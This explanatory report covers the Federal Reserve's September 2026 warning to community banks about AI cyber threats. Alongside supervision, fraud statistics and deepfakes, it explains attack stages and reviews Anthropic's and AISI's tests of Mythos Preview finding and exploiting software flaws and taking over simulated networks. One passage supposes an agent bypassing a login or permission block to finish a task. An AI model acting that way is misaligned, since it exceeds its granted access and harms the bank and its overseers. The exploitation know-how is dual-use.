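# Michelle Bowman's September 2026 Warning to Banks about AI Cyber Threats

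## How US banks are supervised, and how a cyberattack on one works

On September 29, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, spoke about artificial intelligence and cyberattacks to bankers from community banks, which are small, mostly local lenders. Her recorded video opened a two-day workshop in Denver. PYMNTS reported in *Fed's Bowman Says AI Is Blessing and Threat to Bank Security* (2026) that she described AI as both a danger and a benefit to banks.

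Five of the Fed's twelve regional Reserve Banks ran the workshop, now in its fourth year. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *2026 Community Bank Cyber Workshop* (2026), the programme included panels and a table-top exercise, in which people talk through how they would respond to an imagined attack. Bowman, who gave the opening remarks (*Opening remarks by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman*, 2026), had spoken at earlier workshops. The audience was probably already worried about cyberattacks, since cybersecurity has repeatedly been the top concern of community bankers in surveys by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, as Banking Dive reported.

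### Who supervises a US bank

Which agencies supervise a US bank depends mostly on its charter, its licence to operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. State agencies charter the rest and supervise them jointly with a federal agency. That agency is the Fed for banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System ("state member banks") and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for those that haven't. The FDIC also insures deposits at nearly all US banks. The Fed also supervises bank holding companies, the parent companies that own most banks.

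State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). This is a share of the number of banks and is a poor guide to where the money is, since the four largest US banks all have national charters. It also overlaps with the federal agencies' share, because insured state banks have a federal supervisor as well. For many small banks, Bowman's agency supervises the parent company while another agency examines the bank.

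The Federal Reserve and the OCC define community banks differently. The Fed's limit is $10 billion in total assets, according to its *Community Banks*, and its programme for these banks covers more institutions than any of its others. The Fed's *Supervisory Developments* classes banks above that limit as regional up to $100 billion and as large beyond it, with a separate programme for the few whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. The OCC (2026) sets its community bank limit at $30 billion. A bank with $20 billion in assets is therefore a community bank if it is a national bank supervised by the OCC, but a regional bank if it is a state member bank supervised by the Fed. A week after the Denver speech, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed planned to raise the size thresholds at which tougher standards start.

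Supervisors do much of their work through examinations, periodic inspections that can cover a bank's computer systems as well as its loans and capital. Fed examiners mostly inspect a small state member bank at one point in time, on a schedule that Congress set. The usual interval is 12 months, or 18 for smaller banks in good condition. On September 10, 2026, the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC opened the 18-month cycle to more banks by raising the asset limit from $3 billion to $6 billion, as they announced in the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026). Since January 1, 2026, OCC examiners at community banks have had to carry out only the steps that statute or regulation requires. The OCC told them in *Examinations* (2025) to concentrate on "material financial risks", meaning risks large enough to threaten a bank's finances.

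An attacker can go from a first login to a ransom demand in days. An examiner who comes every 18 months can judge how well a bank has prepared, but is very unlikely to be on site during an attack.

### Rules, guidance, findings and speeches

Congress created the post of Vice Chair for Supervision in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The president picks one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board for the post, and the Senate has to confirm the choice. Bowman, a former Kansas bank commissioner, took over in June 2025. By law, she recommends policy to the Board and oversees the supervision of the firms the Fed is responsible for. This gives her a lot of say over what examiners look at, how hard they press, and how the Fed organises them. The overhaul that Berry described, with supervision split into five regions along state lines, is an example.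 She can't adopt a rule alone, because that takes a vote of the Board, where she has one vote. She also can't give orders to the OCC, the FDIC or a state agency.

How a bank must respond to a regulator's statement depends on the statement's form. The strongest form is a rule, which has the force of law. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before adopting one. In a March 4 example from the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, the OCC adopted its definition of "covered community bank", with its $30 billion ceiling, exactly as proposed. Banks that meet the definition can use quicker filing procedures. Agencies in a hurry can issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before they collect comments, as they did with the 18-month cycle. Under one of the rules on cybersecurity, which the three federal agencies adopted in 2021, a bank must tell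 its federal regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred.

Supervisory guidance is a regulator's written statement of what it expects of banks. It lacks the force of a rule, and since 2021 the federal agencies' regulations have barred examiners from citing a bank for a "violation" of guidance. Banks mostly follow it anyway, because examiners draw on it when they judge whether a bank's practices are sound, and few banks want to dispute that judgment with the examiners who rate them. The questions about AI that the state supervisors' umbrella group published in September 2026 are even less binding. According to Pape, examiners may use them but don't have to.

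An examination finding concerns one bank and stays confidential. The examiner records a weakness, often as a "matter requiring attention", and management has to fix it by a deadline. If it doesn't, the agency can lower the bank's rating or escalate to a formal enforcement order and fines. If a bank has an old server that nobody has updated, a finding about that server is far more pressing than a governor's conference speech.

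Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman: AI cyber threats need 'proactive risk management'* that in September Bowman wanted bank boards and managers to be active in preventing cyber incidents. A speech does not bind banks, so no examiner can penalise a bank for ignoring that remark. In a footnote to earlier remarks on AI, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published on May 1, Bowman described the views as "my own and not necessarily those of my colleagues".

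Banks still have reason to take the speech seriously, because Bowman oversees the Fed's examiners and their questions may follow her themes. In 2023, Bowman herself complained that banks were left relying on "general but non-binding statements by policymakers", only to face criticism later, according to *Uncertainty over digital assets traps institutions in supervisory void*, a report by Investing.com. She was talking about digital assets and banks that lend their charters to technology firms, but her complaint applies about as well to a speech about AI.

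### An attack on a small bank, from entry to ransom

An imaginary bank with $400 million in assets, six branches and a three-person IT department can serve as an example. Like most banks of its size, it rents its core system, the software that keeps the accounts, from an outside firm. An attacker has several possible ways in.

One method is phishing, a message that tricks someone into giving access away. A loan officer gets an email that seems to come from the bank's IT department, follows the link to a copy of the usual login page, and types in her password. If the page also asks for the six-digit code from her phone, the attacker can pass the code on to the real site within seconds. He then uses the stolen credentials to log in as her. Because he didn't have to break in, his login looks like an ordinary one.

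Attackers can also get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in how someone has set it up. The device that lets employees connect from home might have one, for example. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to get in. When the maker learns of the flaw, it issues a patch, a repair that each customer has to install. Attackers can compare the old software with the patched version to work out what the flaw was, so each customer needs to install the patch before attackers use the flaw against it. The time between a vulnerability becoming public and a given user installing the patch is called the patch gap. At a bank with three IT people, it can easily last weeks, because someone has to check that the patch won't stop the tellers' software from working. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker doesn't yet know about, so there is no patch to install.

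The attacker can also go through the outside firm. If he breaks into a company that runs software for several hundred banks, he may reach all of them, including our bank, even if it did everything right. This is called third-party risk, and it is a large part of the risk at a bank that owns so little of its technology. Federal regulators have the power to examine such firms directly, which helps, but the bank's own staff can't inspect them nearly as closely.

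The first computer attackers reach rarely has much worth stealing, so they search the network, collect more passwords, and try to gain administrator access, which would let them change anything. Then they move from machine to machine, often with the same maintenance tools the IT department uses, which makes them hard to spot.

How an attack ends depends on what the attacker wants. If he can log in as an employee who sends wire transfers, he can send the bank's money to accounts that accomplices empty the same day. He can also copy customers' records and sell them. Or he can use ransomware, software that encrypts the bank's files so nobody can read them without a key, and demand payment for the key. Careful attackers find and destroy the backups first. Many attackers also copy the data before encrypting it, so they can threaten to publish it if the bank restores its files and refuses to pay.

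Even if the backups survive, the bank may have to wipe and rebuild its machines because it can't tell which ones the attacker has tampered with. In August 2026 the ABA Banking Journal (2026) published a call for banks to be able to restore systems from "bare metal", meaning empty hardware, and for the technology providers that many banks share to be more resilient.

The attacker in this story had to complete a series of steps, and the bank could have stopped him at any of them. So the common saying that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time, is only half right. It holds across many banks, because the attacker can try the same steps on a thousand others, and AI reduces the work each attempt takes.

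### Four meanings of "AI cyber threat"

People use the phrase "AI cyber threat" for at least four different problems, and a measure that works against one can be useless against another.

**Finding and using software flaws faster.** An AI model that is good at reading code can find vulnerabilities in it, and some models can also write the exploit. Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, made bank regulators take notice. Bowman said, as quoted in The Star's *US Fed's Bowman says Mythos shows 'dynamic nature' of AI tools* (2026), that firms can use this capability to fix their own weaknesses, while a malicious user can look for the same weaknesses and exploit them. For the imaginary bank, the main effect is that a patch gap of several weeks becomes more dangerous. The bank doesn't write its own software, so to benefit from the defensive use, it has to wait for its suppliers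 to find the flaws and send out repairs, and then install them.

**Deceiving people more convincingly.** AI can write a phishing email without the spelling mistakes that staff have learned to look for, and can imitate a manager's voice on the phone. A bank can install every patch on the day it comes out and still lose money this way. According to a May summary by the law firm Orrick (2026), Bowman has said that one in five American adults experienced fraud in 2024, and that losses outside credit cards came to $84 billion, of which victims got back only a quarter. She also said that fraud losses are among the largest expenses of community banks. These figures cover all kinds of fraud and don't show how much of it involved AI. In many scams, the criminal never touches the bank's systems and instead persuades a customer to send the money.

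**AI agents that carry out attacks.** An AI agent is a model that uses software tools on its own to do a task in many steps. A criminal can give one a target and leave it to search, log in and move from machine to machine. This matters a good deal for small banks, because a skilled human attacker might not think a $400 million bank is worth a week's work, but running an agent for a week costs much less. An agent could also break into a bank's systems without anyone intending an attack, if a login screen or a permission blocked an ordinary task and the agent bypassed it to finish. The bank's logs might look much the same in both cases, but monitoring criminal groups for signs of a coming attack would give no warning of such an accident.

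**Leaks through the bank's own use of AI.** These leaks may involve no attacker. In *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, Pape (2026) reported in June that a bank employee had uploaded customer data to an AI app that the bank had not authorised. ("Shadow AI" means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval.) The bank says it reached the app's vendor before any model could be trained on the data. Better passwords and faster patching would not have prevented this, because the employee was entitled to log in.

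Banning unapproved apps deals with only part of this, since much of the AI in a small bank comes through its suppliers. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reported in August that community banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulatory standards that account for the added risk. Only a regulator can set those standards, and a speech doesn't set them.

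## 2023 to early 2026: warnings about hackers, deepfakes and small banks

The Federal Reserve Banks of Chicago, Kansas City and St. Louis held the first workshop in the Denver series in February 2023, under the name Midwest Cyber Workshop. Bowman, already a Fed governor but not yet in charge of its bank supervision, gave the opening remarks remotely. She didn't mention AI, though ChatGPT had been released eleven weeks earlier.

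### Ransomware, suppliers and staff

Bowman (2023) began *Welcoming Remarks* with ransomware. In 2021 the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, received more than 1,400 ransomware-related reports worth nearly $1.2 billion, up almost 200% from 2020. One reason was "ransomware-as-a-service", in which gangs rent ransomware to criminals who couldn't write it themselves. Bowman said that small banks suffered disproportionately because they may lack the resources to protect themselves.

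Much of her advice was about people and planning. She said banks should train everyone who has access to their systems, because ransomware often arrives by phishing. They should also formally assess their risks, plan for a ransomware attack, manage their software patches, and talk to their supervisors about cyber risk before an incident happens.

She was more doubtful about what a bank can do when a flaw has no patch yet, or when an attacker has tampered with the software before it arrives. Her example was SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers altered in 2020, so that customers installed malicious code. In such cases she wanted regulators to consider shifting some of the burden from community banks to their suppliers, over whom federal agencies already have considerable power. The incident-reporting rule of 2021 does a little of this by requiring a supplier to tell each affected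 bank as soon as possible about any incident that seriously disrupts its services to banks for four hours or more.

Bankers had also told Bowman that they struggled to find and keep cybersecurity staff. She had no real solution, and the Fed was also recruiting experienced cybersecurity specialists. Small banks therefore had to compete for them with the Fed, their own supervisor, as well as with technology companies and bigger banks.

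AI came up only briefly at the second workshop, in June 2024. In *Opening Remarks*, Bowman (2024) said that generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound) could transform banks' operations but was vulnerable to cyberthreats. She was talking about AI that banks might adopt and then have to protect, and did not describe it as a tool for attackers.

The rest of the speech was mostly about ransomware, suppliers and training again, but she also remarked on how quickly the minimum standard rises. Ten years earlier, she said, few community banks had "immutable" backups, which nobody can alter or delete, or required a second login factor for accounts with special privileges, but by 2024 both were standard. On the second day, bankers worked through an imagined attack with an IBM consultant. According to Community Banking Connections' *2024 Midwest Cyber Workshop Recap* (2024), the lessons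 included alerting supervisors promptly, telling customers when their data could be at risk, and calling the insurer where appropriate.

The 2025 workshop took place in Chicago on June 3 and 4. The event description in the Chicago Fed's *Midwest Cyber Workshop* (2025) lists opening remarks by Bowman, but the agenda gives that slot to two Fed officials, Julie Williams and Steve Curren. Sessions covered cloud computing, emergency communications and trends in cyber threats, and none had AI in its title.

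### Bowman's case for waiting

Bowman had given a whole speech on AI in November 2024, at a symposium in Washington. Bowman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, argued that regulators "need not rush to regulate". She gave several reasons:

- AI covers too many things for one policy. Software that summarises a report for an employee to check is much less risky than software that helps decide who gets a loan, so regulators should look at the use and not at the technology.
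- A bank that uses AI still has to obey the laws on fair lending, data privacy, cybersecurity and so on.
- If the rules for banks are too strict, the activity moves to firms that bank regulators don't supervise, and the risk can come back to the banks from there.
- Regulators understand the technology less well than the firms that build and use it, and should learn more before they change their approach.

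She proposed a "gap analysis", which means comparing the existing rules with the risks and adding new ones only where something is missing.

Bowman used check fraud as an example of the harm excessive caution could do. FinCEN had received over 15,000 reports of it from February to August 2023, involving more than $688 million in actual and attempted fraud. She thought AI might help banks fight it, and noted that the Treasury had credited its fraud-detection tools with preventing or recovering over $4 billion in a year. The Treasury's result is weak evidence that AI would help banks, because machine learning was only one of its tools and, as she acknowledged, the fraud may have been of a different kind.

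Bowman's argument is strongest for a bank's own use of AI. Discrimination in lending is illegal whether a person or a model does it, so a new rule may add little. Her argument is weaker for attacks on banks, because criminals can adopt new tools before regulators finish a gap analysis, and security that satisfied examiners last year may no longer be good enough. In 2024, she said little about such attacks beyond noting that AI could affect banks' cyber-resilience as tools for committing and preventing fraud spread.

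### How a cloned voice gets past a bank

Michael Barr paid far more attention to the attackers. He was Bowman's predecessor as Vice Chair for Supervision, and stayed on as a governor after giving up the post in February 2025. Two months later, Barr (2025), in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, described how criminals use AI to copy a person's voice or face. (He has kept returning to AI since, most recently in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech from November.)

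When a customer phones her bank to send a large payment, the bank may use software that compares her voice with a stored recording, or it may rely on an employee who knows her. Both methods test whether the caller sounds like the customer, so a good voice clone may pass either one. A generative model can learn her tone, inflection and turns of phrase from a short audio sample. A fraudster can also use AI to collect and sort her personal details from the internet, which helps in answering security questions.

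Deepfake video works similarly. Barr described a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fake images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Both improve by competing, until the fakes are very hard to spot. A criminal can then impersonate someone on a video call, or try to fool a system that compares a customer's face with the photo on an identity document.

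Barr gave two examples, neither from a bank. In 2024 an employee of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video meeting with what seemed to be the chief financial officer, and transferred $25 million to thieves. At Ferrari, a caller imitated the chief executive's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The fraud failed when the executive who took the call asked a personal question that only his boss could have answered.

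Barr saw the underlying problem as economic. Each attempt costs a fraudster little, but one failure can cost a bank a great deal, and banks must test every new defence before using it. He wanted to make attacks less likely to work and more expensive to attempt. He suggested that banks use facial recognition, voice analysis and "behavioural biometrics" (which can include how a person types or holds a phone), and look more closely at who receives an unusual payment. He said customers should confirm strange requests through a separate channel and accept "a little friction". He also asked regulators to update their guidance and rules, with allowances for small banks, and supported heavier penalties and more sharing of fraud data.

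Some of these remedies should last longer than others. Programs that detect fakes have to keep up with the programs that make them, and anyone training a generator can use a good detector to make its fakes more convincing. Calling the customer back on the number in the bank's files works however good the fake is, provided the criminal hasn't taken over her phone too. It is also among the cheapest remedies, which matters to a bank with three IT people. But it doesn't protect a customer who has been fooled herself, because she will confirm the payment when the bank calls.

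Small banks can't build the more technical defences themselves. At the same New York conference, Barr said that smaller institutions tend to have weaker cyber practices, and that their core system providers should invest more and make protection affordable (American Banker, *Fed's Barr*). In October 2025, he told a research conference in St. Louis that automated fraud detection hadn't been cost-effective for some community banks, and that he hoped the huge investment in AI would bring the price down (Barr 2025, *Community Banking*).

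He and Bowman largely agreed on this point, since both saw AI as useful against fraud and both wanted more from suppliers. They differed mainly on how ready regulators should be to add to their rules and guidance. By October 2025 Bowman was in charge of supervision. She opened the St. Louis conference by video the day before Barr spoke (Bowman, 2025, *Welcome remarks*). According to a summary by the community banks' trade association, she said that the Fed was refocusing on material financial risks and would prioritize fighting fraud (ICBA, 2025, *Fed's Bowman vows to continue improving regulatory framework for community banks*). Two days later, she mentioned AI and fraud to community bank chief executives only in passing, as topics for the panels (Bowman, 2025, *Opening Remarks*).

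### Two figures to treat with care

Barr said in April 2025 that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years. His source was a press release about attempted fraud from Signicat, a company that sells identity checks. Attempts may well have grown quickly from a low base, but the figure doesn't measure how many succeeded or how much anyone lost.

The other figure changed between Barr's speeches. In April, he said that estimates of the cost of cyber incidents range from 1 to 10 percent of global GDP. In October, he said that the costs "have already grown from 1 percent to 10 percent". He cited the same International Monetary Fund and World Economic Forum publications both times, so he seems to have presented a range of estimates as a tenfold increase. Banking Dive then repeated the claim that costs had grown to 10%. The April version is the one to use, though its wide range mostly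 reflects how little is known about the total.

### What community bankers feared, and what they lost

At the October conference, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2025) presented its annual survey of community banks, which 268 banks in 32 states had answered between April and July. About 58% of them called cybersecurity an extremely important risk, and 94% called it extremely or very important, more than for any other risk in the survey. The second-highest internal risk, the cost and difficulty of introducing new technology, got 81%. Cybersecurity had ranked first among internal risks every year since the survey first included it in 2018.

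AI doesn't seem to have changed the ranking much. Community Banking Connections' *Cybersecurity Threats and the Risk Posed to Community Banks* reported a combined share of 93% in 2023 and nearly 96% in 2024. The share had little room to rise. Differences of two or three points also mean very little, because banks chose whether to take part and CSBS did not test whether they represented the industry.

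The bankers' reported losses look quite different from their fears. In 2024, on average, 59% of a bank's fraud cases involved credit or debit cards, 17% involved checks, and 12% were identity theft or account takeover. Cards and checks together made up about 69% of the money lost. These losses and fears may be consistent, because card fraud is a steady expense that a bank can budget for, while a ransomware attack is rare but could close the bank for days.

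Some of the bankers CSBS interviewed had already encountered AI-assisted fraud. Lloyd Hamm, who runs a group of three banks based in Massachusetts, said that criminals were recording customers' voices on calls to their homes and using AI copies to get past voice-recognition software. In another scheme, fraudsters bought lists of customers, then phoned businesses, pretended to be the bank and asked for their login details. One business gave them its details and called the bank within an hour, but the fraudsters had already taken $16,000. Hamm described them as "AI-assisted", though the scheme might have worked without AI.

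Three-quarters of the banks in the survey outsourced their core services entirely, yet core services were among the technologies they were least satisfied with. When the banks were asked what would make new technology hard to introduce over the next five years, 62% named their core provider's responsiveness and 41% named finding and keeping competent technology staff.

### How much fraud involved AI

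The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. It published its 2025 figures on April 6, 2026, the day before Anthropic announced Mythos. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reported 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. IC3 included a section on AI for the first time in its 25 years, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). It counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million.

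AI therefore appeared in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubled the losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* put the AI-related part of investment fraud at $632 million out of $8.6 billion.

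The true share is almost certainly higher than 4%. The FBI said its AI figures might be too low, and victims who don't realise that a voice or photo was fake won't mention AI in their complaints. Many victims don't complain to the FBI at all. Bowman has cited $84 billion in fraud losses for 2024, about five times what IC3 recorded that year, although the two figures don't cover quite the same things. Nobody knows how much of the unreported fraud involved AI.

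Nearly all the uses of AI that the FBI described were forms of deception. They included fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and bogus videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The other large categories in IC3's list for 2025 also depend heavily on tricking people. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, cost $3 billion, compared with $435 million for data breaches at organisations.

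At the start of 2026 it was reasonable for a small bank to think of AI mainly as something that helped criminals deceive people. Fed officials had described it in much the same way in their speeches. Bowman had warned about zero-days in 2023 without connecting them to AI, and Barr was concerned that criminals would use language models with their safeguards removed to get better at deepfakes. There was some evidence of a wider problem. Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that hackers used its Claude model to carry out much of a spying campaign, but AI-run attacks were not yet a main theme of the Fed's advice to community banks. On April 27, 2026, in a second speech titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman said that the rapid evolution of AI tools had come "much earlier than many expected".

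## April 2026: the Mythos model and the meeting with bank chiefs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model could find flaws in the software that banks run and write working exploits for those flaws with very little human help. The same day, the heads of several of the largest US banks went to the Treasury to hear about the risks the model posed.

### What Anthropic tested

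Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attributed the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, which also made it better at repairing flaws. Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack.

The company's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in a short prompt, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It then either reported finding nothing or described the flaw and supplied a demonstration. For large programs, the researchers first had a model score each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies of Mythos Preview then worked on different files, starting with the highest-scoring. A final copy read the reports and removed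 flaws that were real but trivial.

They focused on open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and on mistakes in how programs handle memory. People have checked the most important open-source programs so often that few easy flaws remain. An automatic tool can also confirm memory flaws with almost no errors, so this part of the evidence is fairly strong.

The model found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would let a remote attacker crash a machine. Searching OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. A 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, would let anyone on the internet take full control of certain servers without logging in. Mythos Preview found this flaw and wrote a working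 exploit for it with no human help after the first request.

Some of the flaws were logic errors, where a program runs exactly as written but the code is wrong. They included ways to log in to an account without the password or the second-factor code, the kind of flaw a bank would worry about most. No automatic tool can confirm logic errors as reliably as other flaws, so the evidence for them is weaker.

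Anthropic also said it had found thousands more flaws rated high or critical, the top two severity ratings. Contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if the remaining reports were as accurate, they would include over a thousand more critical flaws. But that estimate is rough, because Anthropic sends the most severe reports to its contractors first, so the 198 probably weren't a random sample.

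The bigger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the researchers repeated the experiment. They also ran their models on about a thousand open-source projects and used a five-step scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does, on ten fully patched targets.

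Anthropic employees with no security training could get similar results. Some asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit by morning. For a bank, this may matter more than the age of any one flaw, because an attacker no longer needs years of practice.

The model found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs apart from another's, but couldn't write a working exploit for it. It also found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely in the kernel of Linux, the core of an operating system that many servers run. After several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. It did much better when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to gain full control.

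Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. For some of the undisclosed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from its report on the flaw. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company had the report in April, though a match doesn't prove that the flaw is serious.

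### Britain's tests on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model separately. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, covered two kinds of test. One was a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

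These challenges test one skill at a time, while an attack on a company takes many steps across many machines. So AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

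Both kinds of test were easier for the model than a real attack would be. The network had no defenders watching it and lacked common defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It also began with access to the network, which the attacker of the imaginary $400 million bank gets only after the loan officer types her password into the fake page. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, and that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A community bank with good monitoring should be a harder target than the simulation, but AISI's results don't show how much harder.

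Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about how it would perform against industrial equipment. AISI had pointed out where the model got stuck, but American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* misread the result as a complete failure in industrial settings.

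AISI then got a version from later in the same model's development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step network in 3 of 10.

AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. But only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without harder tasks, AISI couldn't tell how far above the trend the model was or whether progress had sped up permanently.

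### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some security experts thought Anthropic was overhyping the model. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* collected several views a week after the announcement. Alex Stamos, of the startup Corridor, called the company's framing a "marketing schtick". The technology investor Ramez Naam described the model as a fairly normal release that was "not bending the curve".

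The security firm Aisle had some evidence for its doubts. It tested small, cheap models, whose weights anyone can download, on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and they "recovered much of the same analysis". Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. However, recognising a flaw that someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. Aisle also has a commercial interest in Fort's argument because it builds such systems.

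Others quoted by American Banker took the threat seriously without being alarmed. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the time for finding and fixing flaws was shrinking from months or years to hours or less, but that defenders now had a chance to repair many of the internet's hidden bugs. Jake Scheetz of the security firm NetSPI said defenders rarely get such a capability clearly ahead of attackers, and that either panicking or shrugging it off would waste the opportunity.

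Another complaint was about secrecy. Anthropic gave the model only to selected firms, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, which was not among those firms, said that scrutiny improves security more than concealment does. Someone could agree with him and still think the model is as dangerous as Anthropic claimed.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separated the ability to find flaws from the ability to build exploits. People arguing about Mythos had often conflated the two.

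The evidence on exploits favours Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were about equal because they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy for both models that their scores could hardly differ.

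Two newer and harder tests showed the gap. Academic researchers built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, and a model has to turn each flaw into an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could run code of its choice in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model with the same set-up could do so in any of them. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws in a wider range of software, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours, against 15 for Opus 4.6, though with protections such as memory randomisation switched off. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, and ExploitBench's makers then verified the results.

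The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of published high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving out up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Several AI tools had reportedly checked the code before, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools. This suggests that the earlier tools were already good, though it may also mean that curl had few serious flaws left. Anthropic's partners were more positive. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared the model to an elite security researcher.

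The security firm XBOW also had ten experts test Mythos. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

On the whole, Anthropic was right about what mattered most to the banks. Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend in building exploits on every reasonable reading of Epoch AI's index, so Naam's claim that it didn't bend the curve is wrong for that skill. The sceptics had a stronger case about finding flaws, since other models could do much of that work, and about well-defended networks, since nobody had tested the model against one. But if a cheap model can find half the flaws that Mythos Preview can, keeping Mythos Preview away from criminals protects banks less than it seems to.

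For months, attackers did not seem to make much use of such models. GPT-5.5 came out without causing a disaster. As late as September 22, the journalist Alexander Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This is only weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because few criminals could use Mythos Preview itself and criminals need time to adopt new tools.

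### Overtaken within eight months

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing around Project Glasswing, predicted that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. His prediction came true for hacking in less than eight months.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defined a model as Critical if it can either find zero-days and write exploits for them in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Since the benchmark's flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, where it did far better than the company's previous model and used two zero-days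 it had discovered along the way.

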